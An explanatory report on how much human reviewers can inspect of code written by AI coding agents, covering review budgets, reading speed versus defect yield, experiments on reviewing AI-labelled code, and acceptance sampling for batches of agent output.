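# Human review of agent-written code: how much a reviewer can inspect, and what sampling leaves unseen

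## Coverage, depth and the review budget

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged, or soon after. It began as a formal procedure in which a group went through the code line by line in long meetings, as Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Most teams today use a much lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read the change in a web tool, then approve it or ask for corrections.

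Lighter review kept pace with the writing of code, though nobody had planned it that way. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. That changed with coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit the change themselves. An agent can write a thousand lines in the time a person needs for a few paragraphs of prose, and people read no faster than they used to. Whoever is responsible for the code now has to decide how much of it to read, and how carefully.

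### How a change gets merged

A team keeps its program in a shared repository. An author edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines beside the old ones and includes a written description. Merging the pull request adds those changes to the shared copy.

An agent usually starts writing code after a person gives it a task. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes the next stage, in which a language model works in a loop, using tools to read and write files, run commands and run tests. It fixes what fails and repeats the loop until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The agent then opens the pull request. The code has typically passed some tests by then, so the remaining faults tend to be ones those tests miss.

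Automated checks come next. A server builds the program and runs the project's own tests, and in many teams a second AI system reads the change and leaves comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps of human review, where there is any. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who inspect the changed lines and comment on them. The author answers and revises, and this repeats until the reviewers accept or reject the change. With agent-written code, the person who launched the agent may simply pass the comments back to it, and the agent then produces a new version for the reviewer to read.

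*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how Gerrit, a widely used review tool, automatically merges a change once it meets the team's conditions. A team may require, for example, one positive score from a reviewer and one from a verifier, which may be a program that runs tests. A team can therefore switch to auto-approval, which means merging on automated checks alone, just by deleting the reviewer's score from the conditions.

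A human may review a change before the merge, when rejecting it still keeps it out. In deferred review, the human looks after the merge, when the code may already be running. The reviewer can then repair the code or revert it, which means making a second change that undoes the first. A change may also get no human review.

These are hard to tell apart in the records. The person who launched the agent may have watched it work and read everything it wrote, and could be counted either as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests on public GitHub get more or less independent review than people's. A blank record is ambiguous too, because maintainers can inspect a pull request without leaving a comment (*These Aren't the Reviews You're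 Looking For*, 2026).

### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and found that the leading motive for code review was finding defects. What they call code improvement was a close second. This means making code more readable and consistent and removing parts that no longer do anything, so that the program is easier to change later. Developers also valued review for spreading knowledge, because the reviewer learns how a part of the system works and more than one person on the team then understands it.

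Reviewers' comments did not closely match their leading motive for review, which was finding defects. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted a sample of comments, the most common kind was about code improvement. Only a small minority were about defects, and most of those concerned simple logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird suggest that finding defects takes more understanding of the change than almost any other part of reviewing, and that this understanding is what reviewers most often lack.

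The remaining purpose of review is accountability. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists it among the traditional functions of review, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct human attention while a named person makes the final decision. Even Monperrus, who argues that human review should stop being mandatory, would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where somebody must be legally responsible.

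These purposes make different demands on a reader's time. Removing a defect is equally useful whether a person or a machine found it, but knowledge of the code spreads only to people who have read it. Someone can also become accountable for a change without reading it, since anyone can click "approve". The practitioner blog Understanding Data considers skimming a change and then approving it worse than openly not reviewing it, because colleagues take the approval as evidence that a human understood the change.

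### Coverage, depth and yield

Coverage is the share of changes that at least one human reviewed. It can also be measured as a share of lines. McIntosh and colleagues computed both measures but kept only one, because the two were so closely correlated in the open-source projects they studied. They need not be correlated elsewhere. Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests in a week, 90 of them 50 lines long and 10 of them 1,550 lines long, for 20,000 lines in all. A reviewer who reads 40 of the short ones has covered 40% of the changes but only 10% of the lines.

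Depth is how closely the reviewer read a change. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers use stand-ins. McIntosh and colleagues used three: whether only the author had approved the change, whether it was approved at a rate faster than 200 lines an hour, and whether it was accepted without any comment from a teammate. All three are crude. Review time is counted from when the author uploads the change, so a pull request that sat untouched overnight and then got a ten-second glance counts as an unhurried review. An approval without comments might follow a careful reading that found no problems. A comment might be an instruction to an agent rather than a judgement on the code, so *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* separates the two.

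Yield is the share of defects in reviewed code that the review finds. The term goes back to the software engineer Watts Humphrey. Turk (1997), in lecture slides based on Humphrey's book, defines it as the percentage of all defects found over the life of the system that were found in review or inspection. That total grows over the years as more defects are found, and it never includes defects that nobody discovers, so a measured yield is probably somewhat too high.

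Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of review from about 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. At one point they used a single concept called "review rigor", but they had to split it because it mixed the reviewer's attention and skill with the time the review takes and the problems it catches. Similar confusion arises when someone reports that "everything gets reviewed", because this describes the coverage of review but not its depth or how many problems it catches.

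Reviewing every change to a component did not always keep defects out of Qt, a large open-source framework for building applications. In version 5.0.0, 1,201 of the 1,339 components had every change reviewed. McIntosh and colleagues counted defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. By their counts, 18% of the fully reviewed components had at least one such defect, compared with 23% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In version 5.1.0 the difference was much larger, 11% against 35%, and was significant. Among the fully reviewed components, those where more changes had gone through without discussion tended to have more defects, in both Qt releases and in ITK, an image-analysis toolkit. These are correlations, and a regression cannot fully account for the many differences between components, but they are consistent with the idea that depth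 of review matters once coverage is complete.

### The budget identity

The review budget is the number of human hours available for reading changes in some period. Call it H. Let r be the number of changed lines a reviewer gets through in an hour, and L the number of changed lines the team and its agents produce in the same period. The reviewers can then inspect r × H lines, which is the team's supervision bandwidth, and coverage measured in lines is

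c = rH / L

up to a maximum of 1, when they have read everything.

A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for five hours a week covers 2,000 lines. Understanding Data treats roughly that hourly rate as an hour's worth of well-read code. If the agents produce 20,000 lines a week, coverage is 10%. To cover all of it in the same five hours, the reviewer would have to read 4,000 lines an hour, which is more than one line every second, with no pauses to think or write a comment.

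More review hours would help, up to a point. At 400 lines an hour, 20,000 lines take 50 hours, more than a full working week for one person doing nothing else. A team that raises its budget from five hours to twenty can review 40% of those lines, but if output doubles the next week, coverage falls to 20%. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says "Reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", while each developer's output of generated code multiplies.

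The reading speed r also varies. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that a small change in an unfamiliar part of the program often forces them to read far more code than the change contains, which takes time from the same hour. Agent-written code may make this worse. A human author can usually explain a change, but an agent's reasoning, as Osmani observes, mostly disappears once the code is finished, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Reviewers also have to read revised versions. The figure of 400 is therefore a convenience for the arithmetic, and real teams may manage less.

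Coverage leads to defects in one more step. Suppose the week's 20,000 lines contain D defects, and chance alone decides which changes the reviewer reads. On average the reviewed part then contains c × D of them. The review finds a fraction y of those, where y is the yield, so it finds c × y × D. Dividing by D gives the share of all defects that the review catches:

share caught = c × y

Turk's slides give an average yield of about 70% for students trained in Humphrey's method. As an illustration, suppose the week's code has 100 defects and a reviewer with that yield reads 10% of it. About 10 defects fall in the part the reviewer reads, and the reviewer finds 7. Of the 93 that remain, 3 are in the code that was read and 90 are in unread code, so a better reviewer reading the same amount could catch at most 3 more. These figures are averages over many weeks, and how far a single week can differ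 from them depends on the sample size.

The same formula shows when reading faster catches more defects. Replacing c with rH/L gives (H/L) × r × y for the share caught. With the hours and the output fixed, that share depends only on the product of speed and yield, so reading ten times as fast catches more defects if yield falls by less than a factor of ten. In the example, skimming all 20,000 lines would catch more defects than carefully reading a tenth of them if the skim found more than 7% of the defects in those 20,000 lines. Because 7% is a low threshold, skimming is not obviously a bad choice. Measurements of reading speed and defects found are needed to tell whether a person reading a line a second reaches that threshold.

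### Four ways to spend too few hours

The most common response to a growing queue is to read faster. Agarwal and colleagues found this throughout what practitioners write about agents. One practitioner says of a colleague with 200 pull requests to review, "they're skimming, not reading". Nobody has to decide to skim, and recorded coverage stays high while yield drops by an unknown amount. Keeping a human approval step does not reveal the drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that when teams report large volumes of generated code with such a step, the volume does not show how deep the reviews went or whether they changed any verdicts.

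A team can instead read only a sample. Osmani expects people to move towards sampling, spot-checking and auditing because he thinks there is already too much code to read every line. The formula above holds only if the sample is chosen at random. A reviewer who opens whatever is short or at the top of the list has no good reason to assume that the unread code is similar.

The team can instead read only the riskiest changes. The share of defects caught is then the share that lies in the selected changes multiplied by the yield, rather than c × y. If the riskiest tenth of the lines held 40% of the defects, a reviewer with a 70% yield would catch 28% of all defects in the same five hours, compared with 7% from a random tenth. Understanding Data ranks changes by how much damage a mistake would do, so that a reviewer with only an hour spends it on logins and payments rather than on the files that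 come first alphabetically. The gain depends on the ranking being right. No one reads a dangerous change that has a low score, and the changes people did read are a poor guide to it, because the team selected them for their high scores.

The fourth response is to hand the reading to an automated reviewer, which has no five-hour limit and can go through every line. Some teams let it only comment, while others let it approve changes. *Beyond Code Generation* asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Monperrus accepts that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of fault it tends to write, and proposes requiring several reviewing agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a merge.

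An automated reviewer can also change what human reviewers do, even where human approval is still required. In a 2026 issue of *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reported hearing of developers who simply approve a pull request if the AI reviewer has no real comments. This evidence is anecdotal, but a repository where people work like that would show complete human review coverage, including for code that no human had read.

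## How fast a reviewer can read and still find defects

Advice to developers usually puts the limit at about 400 lines, sometimes per review and sometimes per hour. Understanding Data, for example, says that reviewers are most effective at roughly 300 to 400 lines an hour and that their effectiveness collapses after about an hour of continuous reading. Both limits come from a study at Cisco that SmartBear, which sells code-review software, finished in 2006. Research on programmers who logged their own mistakes suggests a slower speed of 200 lines an hour.

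Besides the limit on reading speed, a team with a fixed review budget needs to know how quickly yield falls as reviewers read faster. Neither body of research measured that well.

### The Cisco study

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is SmartBear's own summary of the study. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, before checking it in. They completed 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code using SmartBear's product, Code Collaborator, which automatically recorded the lines, person-hours and defects. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers worked on production code, without meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

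A blog post about the study's full chapter, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, explains how SmartBear counted defects. The company did not consider its own defect log reliable enough, so it read the discussions in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. It counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so renaming a variable for clarity counted as much as fixing a security hole. SmartBear's count probably includes some tidying, since Bacchelli and Bird found that code improvement was the most common kind of review comment at Microsoft.

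Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, although 61% of the reviews found none. Those who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, the number per line was below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear concluded that reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that anyone reading faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. The chapter reports the best detection below 300 lines an hour, so the results do not show a peak at 400.

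These figures measure defects found per line, not yield, because SmartBear had no count of the defects that reviewers missed. They can stand in for yield only if fast and slow reviewers read equally faulty code, and there is reason to doubt this. A reviewer of clean code has nothing to write up and finishes sooner, so fast reviews would find fewer defects even if everyone paid the same attention.

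SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* nevertheless claims that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70–90% of the defects. That figure could not have come from the Cisco data alone. SmartBear's summary gives a rule of thumb of at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines of new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If MeetingPlace had 50 defects per 1,000 lines, the 32 that reviewers found would be a yield of 64%. If it had only 20 to 30, the yield would be over 100%, which is impossible.

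The SmartBear chapter behind the 400-line limit also found that reviewers discovered defects at a roughly constant rate of around 15 an hour, though people who repeat the limit rarely mention this. Whatever the size of the review, 94% stayed under 20 an hour. Someone who finds 15 defects an hour while reading 469 lines an hour finds 32 per 1,000 lines, which is the study's average. If everyone found 15 an hour regardless of speed, reviewers would fall below that average once they read faster than 469 lines an hour, which is very close to the 450-line threshold SmartBear reported. The limit may therefore come largely from dividing a steady number of findings by a growing number of lines. The fit is only rough, since so many reviews found nothing, but it makes the threshold weak evidence that people stop understanding code at that speed.

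SmartBear's study also had no control group. SmartBear claimed that its reviewers found defects seven times faster than reviewers in four studies of older, more formal methods, but nobody had reviewed MeetingPlace using those methods. Reading speeds varied widely, even between people reviewing the same code, and SmartBear found no clear link between speed and the size or author of the change.

### Programmers who logged their own mistakes

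Measuring yield requires some count of the defects that the review missed. The personal software process, Watts Humphrey's method for training individual programmers, provides one. Developers review their own program and log each defect they find, along with the stages in which they introduced and removed it. Defects that the review misses tend to turn up later, when the developer compiles or tests the program.

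Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of this data, covering 371 and 246 programs. They found that reading speed significantly affected the share of defects developers removed, even after accounting for the developers' ability and other features of the process. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews. This supports the existing recommendation to read at that speed, but it does not mean that the share of defects caught drops suddenly above 200 lines an hour.

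This is better evidence than SmartBear's, and it shows a lower yield than SmartBear advertises, even though SmartBear's recommended session allows reading up to twice as fast. But it shares a weakness with the Cisco data. The method counts time spent repairing defects during review as review time, so a developer who finds and fixes many defects appears to have read slowly. Some of the relationship between slow reading and high yield may exist because fixing more defects lengthens the recorded review time.

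The developers were also reading programs they had written themselves. They knew what the code was supposed to do, which a colleague would have to work out, but they may have missed defects caused by their own misunderstandings. It is hard to say whether someone reading an agent's code at the same speed would find more defects or fewer.

### Size, fatigue, file order and security

Reviewers at Cisco found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear advised keeping reviews below 200 lines and treated 400 as the maximum. In one white paper, it claims that the number of defects found per line is almost zero after 400. Part of the pattern comes from measuring defects per line, because a single comment on a 20-line change counts as 50 defects per 1,000 lines. Short reviews will therefore include some very high figures along with many zeros. The 2,500 reviews at Cisco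 covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so either many were much longer than the recommended maximum or at least some were enormous.

More recent support for the limit is also hard to interpret. *Modern Code Review*, an online guide, cites work by Mariotto and colleagues (2025) on 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects. According to the guide, 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how much of the code was in pull requests of that size. If two-thirds of it was, reviewers would find about two-thirds of the defects there even if they read everything with equal care.

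Small changes are easier to review, but splitting a large change does not give the reviewer more time. SmartBear's chapter recommends spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line. A reviewer who normally reads 400 lines an hour gets through about 33 lines in five minutes, so splitting a change into smaller pieces than that makes the whole review take longer.

Fatigue limits how a team can use its review hours. In O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, a book chapter by Cohen, reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes at first, and the rate drops suddenly at around 60 minutes. That starting rate is six defects an hour, compared with 15 at Cisco, so the two sources probably count different things. SmartBear's summary gets its one-hour limit partly by dividing a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. That calculation isn't evidence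 of fatigue, but SmartBear also cites its own data and other studies. If the limit is even roughly right, five people reviewing for an hour each will catch more defects than one person reviewing for five hours in an afternoon.

The order of the files can also affect which defects a reviewer finds. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that files shown earlier received more comments. They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, putting one defect in each of two files and varying which file came first. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect whether reviewers notice a defect in it.

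Some defects are hard to find wherever they are in the code. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. No one found them all, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more effective. A yield measured on ordinary programming mistakes could therefore greatly overstate the share of security flaws that reviewers find, and these may be the defects a team most wants to catch.

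McIntosh and colleagues studied defects in open-source components after release. They estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low reviewer participation, which they used as a proxy for review depth, with up to five. This gives some support to reading fewer changes more thoroughly. The support is weaker for a team that reads only a tenth of its code, because many of the components in the study already had very high coverage.

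### The speed that catches the most defects

In the earlier formula, defects caught are proportional to speed times yield, or r × y(r) once yield is allowed to depend on speed. If yield falls smoothly, the product stops growing when

y(r) + r × y′(r) = 0

where y′(r) is the rate at which yield changes with speed. At that point, reading 1% faster costs 1% of the yield. Below that speed it pays to read faster, and above it the reviewer loses more by missing defects than they gain by covering more code.

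The studies suggest two reading speeds, 200 and 450 lines an hour. In the earlier example, 20,000 lines contain 100 defects, or 5 per 1,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer reads 1,000 lines in five hours. With a yield of 50%, the bottom of Kemerer and Paulk's "more than half", the reviewer catches 2.5 of the 5 defects in those lines. At 450 lines an hour, the reviewer reads 2,250 lines in the same five hours. Those lines contain 11.25 defects, so the reviewer needs a yield of only 22% to catch 2.5.

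Neither study measured yield at both speeds, so they cannot show which speed is better. If SmartBear's constant hourly rate holds, yield falls in proportion as speed rises, and reviewers find the same number of defects in an hour however fast they read. Reading 400 lines an hour would then have no special advantage for a team trying to catch as many defects as possible.

A constant rate can't continue indefinitely, because at some speed nobody can read the code. Suppose yield is 50% at 200 lines an hour and falls linearly to zero at 1,000, the speed above which SmartBear doubts that the reviewer is looking at the code at all. The linear decline is an assumption, but it illustrates the trade-off between speed and yield for someone doing five hours of review a week.

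| Lines an hour | Lines read | Defects in those lines | Yield | Defects caught | Defects missed in code that was read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 12.5 | 31% | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| 800 | 4,000 | 20 | 13% | 2.5 | 17.5 |

On this assumption, the best speed is 500 lines an hour, and 200 and 800 are as good as each other. But a reviewer who reads at 500 misses more than two-thirds of the defects in the code they approve. A team that wants to catch as many defects as possible across all its code might accept this, but one that relies on each approval to mean that a change is safe should read more slowly, even though it will catch fewer defects in total. Slowing down also makes sense for code where defects are more common or more harmful, because extra review time there prevents more harm.

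Neither study gives a yield for reviewers skimming 4,000 lines an hour, so neither shows directly whether they would reach the 7% threshold worked out earlier. If SmartBear is right about 1,000 lines an hour, someone reading four times as fast will probably find almost nothing that requires following the program's logic, though they might notice a password left in the code or a file that shouldn't be there.

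### Reviewers of AI-written code

All of these measurements come from code that people wrote. Several newer experiments test how people review code they believe an AI wrote, and some of them use human-written code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code that developers had published before October 2021, ahead of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The experimenters inserted faults and signs of poor design. In one condition, a header attributed selected parts to a fictional tool, Code-ForgeAI, and included a time and a prompt to make this believable. In the other, the same parts had no label, so any difference in how people read them should come from the label. As the title indicates, reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but scrutinised it to the same degree. If the extra time does not help them find more faults, labelling code as AI-written only makes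 review take longer.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) used a less conspicuous label, a line in the commit message disclosing whether the author had used AI. The experimenters randomised this disclosure and the author's seniority. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code and rated their quality, readability and security. Seniority biased the reviews, but AI disclosure did not. The ratings measure participants' opinions of the code and may not reflect how many defects they would catch.

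An experiment by Singh and colleagues came closer to measuring missed defects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The experimenters varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity may therefore matter more than the label, and a team could reduce it by asking its agents for simpler code.

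Smaller experiments have given mixed results. In one described by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the requests were labeled as machine-written. In another, 28 participants validated and repaired code from a language model. Telling them that a model had written it increased some of their checking and improved some measures of their performance. Because they were repairing the code as well as judging it, the benefit might not apply to someone who only has to approve a change.

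Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are hard to reconcile with the weak effects of labels in the larger experiments. Respondents may be describing how they think they ought to review. They may also be reacting to features of real agent-written pull requests that a label on a short piece of code does not reproduce, such as the absence of an author who can explain the change.

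Records of real reviews do not show how many defects the reviewers missed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers could have been scrutinizing the code more closely, but it could also be that the code needed more correction, or that the agent misunderstood the comments and had to try again.

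An AI system can also assist the reviewer by summarising the change or commenting on it first. Most of the evidence concerns whether developers act on the AI's suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments on GitHub led to changes, while the rate for valid AI comments ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. Comments on a specific block of changed lines worked better than general comments on the whole pull request. Neither result shows whether people who read the AI's comments then found more or fewer defects themselves.

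*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta that measured an AI system's effect on human reviewers, though only on their time. For five weeks in late 2024, the system wrote patches to resolve reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when more of these patches appeared, and engineers said they felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the author's code. Total time in review, including the author's fixes, rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant. When Meta showed the patches only to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, review times no longer increased.

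The Cisco study contains a rough precedent for AI summaries. In about 15% of its reviews, authors added notes explaining their changes before the review began, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear thought the authors might have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading a sample of these reviews, SmartBear favoured the first explanation, because reviewers still argued with the notes and discussed other parts of the code. The blogger who read the full chapter leaned towards the second, and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which SmartBear did not report.

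Agents also explain their changes in pull request descriptions. An agent can write a fluent description without rechecking its work, so SmartBear's more optimistic explanation may not apply. To test this, researchers would need to give reviewers agent-written changes with known faults, show an AI summary or comment to a random half of the reviewers, and count the faults each group found. None of these studies ran that test or measured how the yield on agent-written code changes with reading speed.

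## Random sampling: what a sample of changes can show

The reviewer in the earlier example has five hours a week for 100 new pull requests, which is enough to read about ten of them well. If the reviewer picks those ten at random, the team can draw some conclusions about the other ninety. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, most teams with coding agents instead read whatever looks important. The post proposes borrowing a method from factories, where inspectors check a random sample from each batch and then accept or reject the whole batch. The method carries over to code, but it gives a team weaker assurance than it gives a factory, because reading a change takes far longer than measuring a bolt and reviewers miss a lot.

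### Lots, samples and acceptance numbers

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and the US military later used the method to test bullets. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none would risk failures in battle. NIST also recommends sampling when full inspection costs too much or takes too long, which can apply to pull requests even though reading one doesn't destroy it.

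In factory inspection, a batch is called a lot. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) required each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of one type of product made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. For agent-written code, tianpan.co suggests that a lot could be something like a week's dependency updates from a single workflow.

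Mixing changes from different agents in one lot would be a mistake. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 45% of those from GitHub Copilot. Projects reject changes for many reasons besides defects, but with rates that far apart, a passing result for the mixed lot would be weak evidence about either agent's changes.

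A sampling plan sets two numbers in advance: the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the maximum number of defective items the sample can contain for the lot to pass. For lots of 151 to 280 items, one plan in the military tables has a sample size of 50 and an acceptance number of 1. If the inspector finds two or more defective items in the sample, the whole lot fails, including the items nobody inspected; otherwise it passes.

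Buyers chose a plan by its acceptable quality level, the worst average defect rate they would consider satisfactory over a long series of lots. The plan above uses a level of 1%. Different faults can have different levels. For example, tianpan.co suggests 4% for cosmetic issues in generated documentation and 0.1% for incorrect refund decisions. The Department of Defense said that choosing a level did not give the supplier the right to deliver any defective item. A software team would likewise want to fix every defect in its sample, even when the batch passes.

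### How often a bad batch passes

The operating characteristic curve shows the chance that a lot passes at each possible defect rate. For a sample of 50 with an acceptance number of 1, that chance is

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49

where p is the share of defective items. The first term is the chance of finding none and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The table gives some points on the curve, first for a reviewer who notices the defect in every defective change, then for one who notices it half the time.

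| Defective changes in the batch | Chance of passing if the reviewer notices every defect | Chance of passing if the reviewer notices half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 91% | 97% |
| 2% | 74% | 91% |
| 5% | 28% | 64% |
| 8% | 8% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% | 28% |

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot that is good enough, which is 9% under this plan for a lot with a defect rate of exactly 1%. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that the buyer would want to reject. If a team regards a defect rate of 8% as unacceptable, the chance of accepting a lot at that rate is also about 8% with a perfect reviewer. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual targets as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

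Lowering both risks takes a larger sample, especially when the good and bad rates are close together. In one of the chapter's examples, a plan for 500 items needs a sample of 51 to accept lots with 5% defective about 95% of the time and lots with 15% defective about 20% of the time. If the buyer wants the same protection against lots with 8% defective, the sample rises to 226.

The last column of the table, in which the reviewer notices half the defects, is probably closer to code review. Kemerer and Paulk measured a slightly higher detection rate for programmers reading at 200 lines an hour or less. When half the defects are missed, a batch in which 8% of changes are defective passes 40% of the time, so a team that copies a factory table without adjusting for missed defects will overestimate its protection.

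Reading time also limits the sample size. In the running example, a change averages 200 lines, which takes half an hour to read at 400 lines an hour. A sample of 50 would take 25 hours, but the reviewer has five, enough for a sample of ten. With that sample and an acceptance number of zero, even a perfect reviewer would pass 60% of batches in which 5% of the changes are defective. The defect rate has to reach about 20% before nine batches in ten fail.

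### Catching defects and judging the process

Suppose an agent follows an outdated instruction and, as a result, 200 of its 1,000 changes contain a defect. A reviewer reads 50 changes at random and has a 50% chance of noticing each defect in them. On average the reviewer finds five of the 200 defects, so reviewing the sample removes very few of them. But the reviewer has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, and five in a sample of 50 is plenty of reason to stop the workflow and look for a cause. Correcting the instruction then prevents defects in future changes, and the team knows what to search for in existing ones.

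The chance of finding at least one defective change is

P(find at least one) = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

where p is the share of changes that are defective, s is the chance that a reviewer notices the defect in a defective change, and n is the number of changes read. If each defective change contains one defect, s is the yield. Each reading turns up a defect with probability ps, so all n readings come up empty with probability (1 − ps)^n. The formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample.

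Finding rare defects takes far more reading. If 1% of changes are defective, a perfect reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen changes has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective change. A reviewer who catches only half of the defective changes they read has a 78% chance, and must read about 600 to reach 95%. If only one change in a thousand is defective, even a perfect reviewer must read about 3,000 for the same chance. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single serious security hole, though it works well for noticing mistakes that an agent makes often.

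At half an hour each, 300 reviews take 150 hours, or 30 weeks for the reviewer with five hours a week. By then the team may have changed the model, the instructions or the tests, so the earliest reviews would be evidence about a process it no longer uses. Pooling results from many weeks makes sense only while the process stays roughly the same.

How well a sample shows the quality of a process depends mostly on the number of changes the reviewer reads, rather than their share of the total. According to tianpan.co, the standard tables set a sample of 50 for a lot of 500 but only 125 for a lot of 3,200, where a flat 10% rule would take 320. If a team's agents double their output and review hours stay the same, the share of defects that reviewers catch falls by half, but the sample shows about as much about the process as it did before.

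NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality. If a reviewer finds five defective changes in a random sample of 50, the team can be confident that the lot has a problem but can't tell precisely how many of its changes are defective. The defect rate in the sample is 10%, but a standard 95% interval for the whole lot runs from about 4% to 21%, without allowing for defects the reviewer missed.

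Mistakes also come in clusters, because an agent can repeat the same error across a dozen changes in one repository. Random sampling still works within a single batch, since every change has the same chance of selection. But ten weeks of good results are not a reliable forecast of the eleventh if those results had a common cause that has since changed. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025), which is about construction materials, makes the related point that ignoring correlation over time can make acceptance probabilities look too favourable.

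What a team should do with a failed batch is harder to settle than the statistics. In tianpan.co's proposal, a person reviews every remaining pull request in the batch and audits the workflow's recent merged output. Factories call this rectification. If N is the size of the lot and P the chance that it passes, the average number of items inspected is

n + (1 − P)(N − n)

Suppose a reviewer samples 50 changes from each lot of 2,000, accepts the lot if no more than 2 are defective, and otherwise inspects the rest. The reviewer then inspects an average of about 77 changes per lot when 1% are defective, and about 950 when 5% are. A team that took up sampling because it could not read everything won't have time to inspect that many, so it would more realistically hold or revert the rejected batch, fix the workflow and have the agent redo the work.

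### When the sample contains no defects

An agent may still make mistakes even if a reviewer finds none in 50 randomly sampled changes. The rule of three puts the approximate 95% upper limit for the defect rate at 3 divided by the number of changes read, which here is 3/50, or 6%. At that limit, a sample of n changes would contain no defects only about 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the defect rate p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

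Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. According to *The First Positive* (2022), an article on false positives in testing, the rule agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point for samples larger than 30.

The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every defect in the changes they inspect. If they notice each defect only with probability s, the upper limit on the defect rate after n clean reviews becomes 3/(ns). With s = 0.5, 50 clean reviews are still consistent with a defect rate as high as about 12%.

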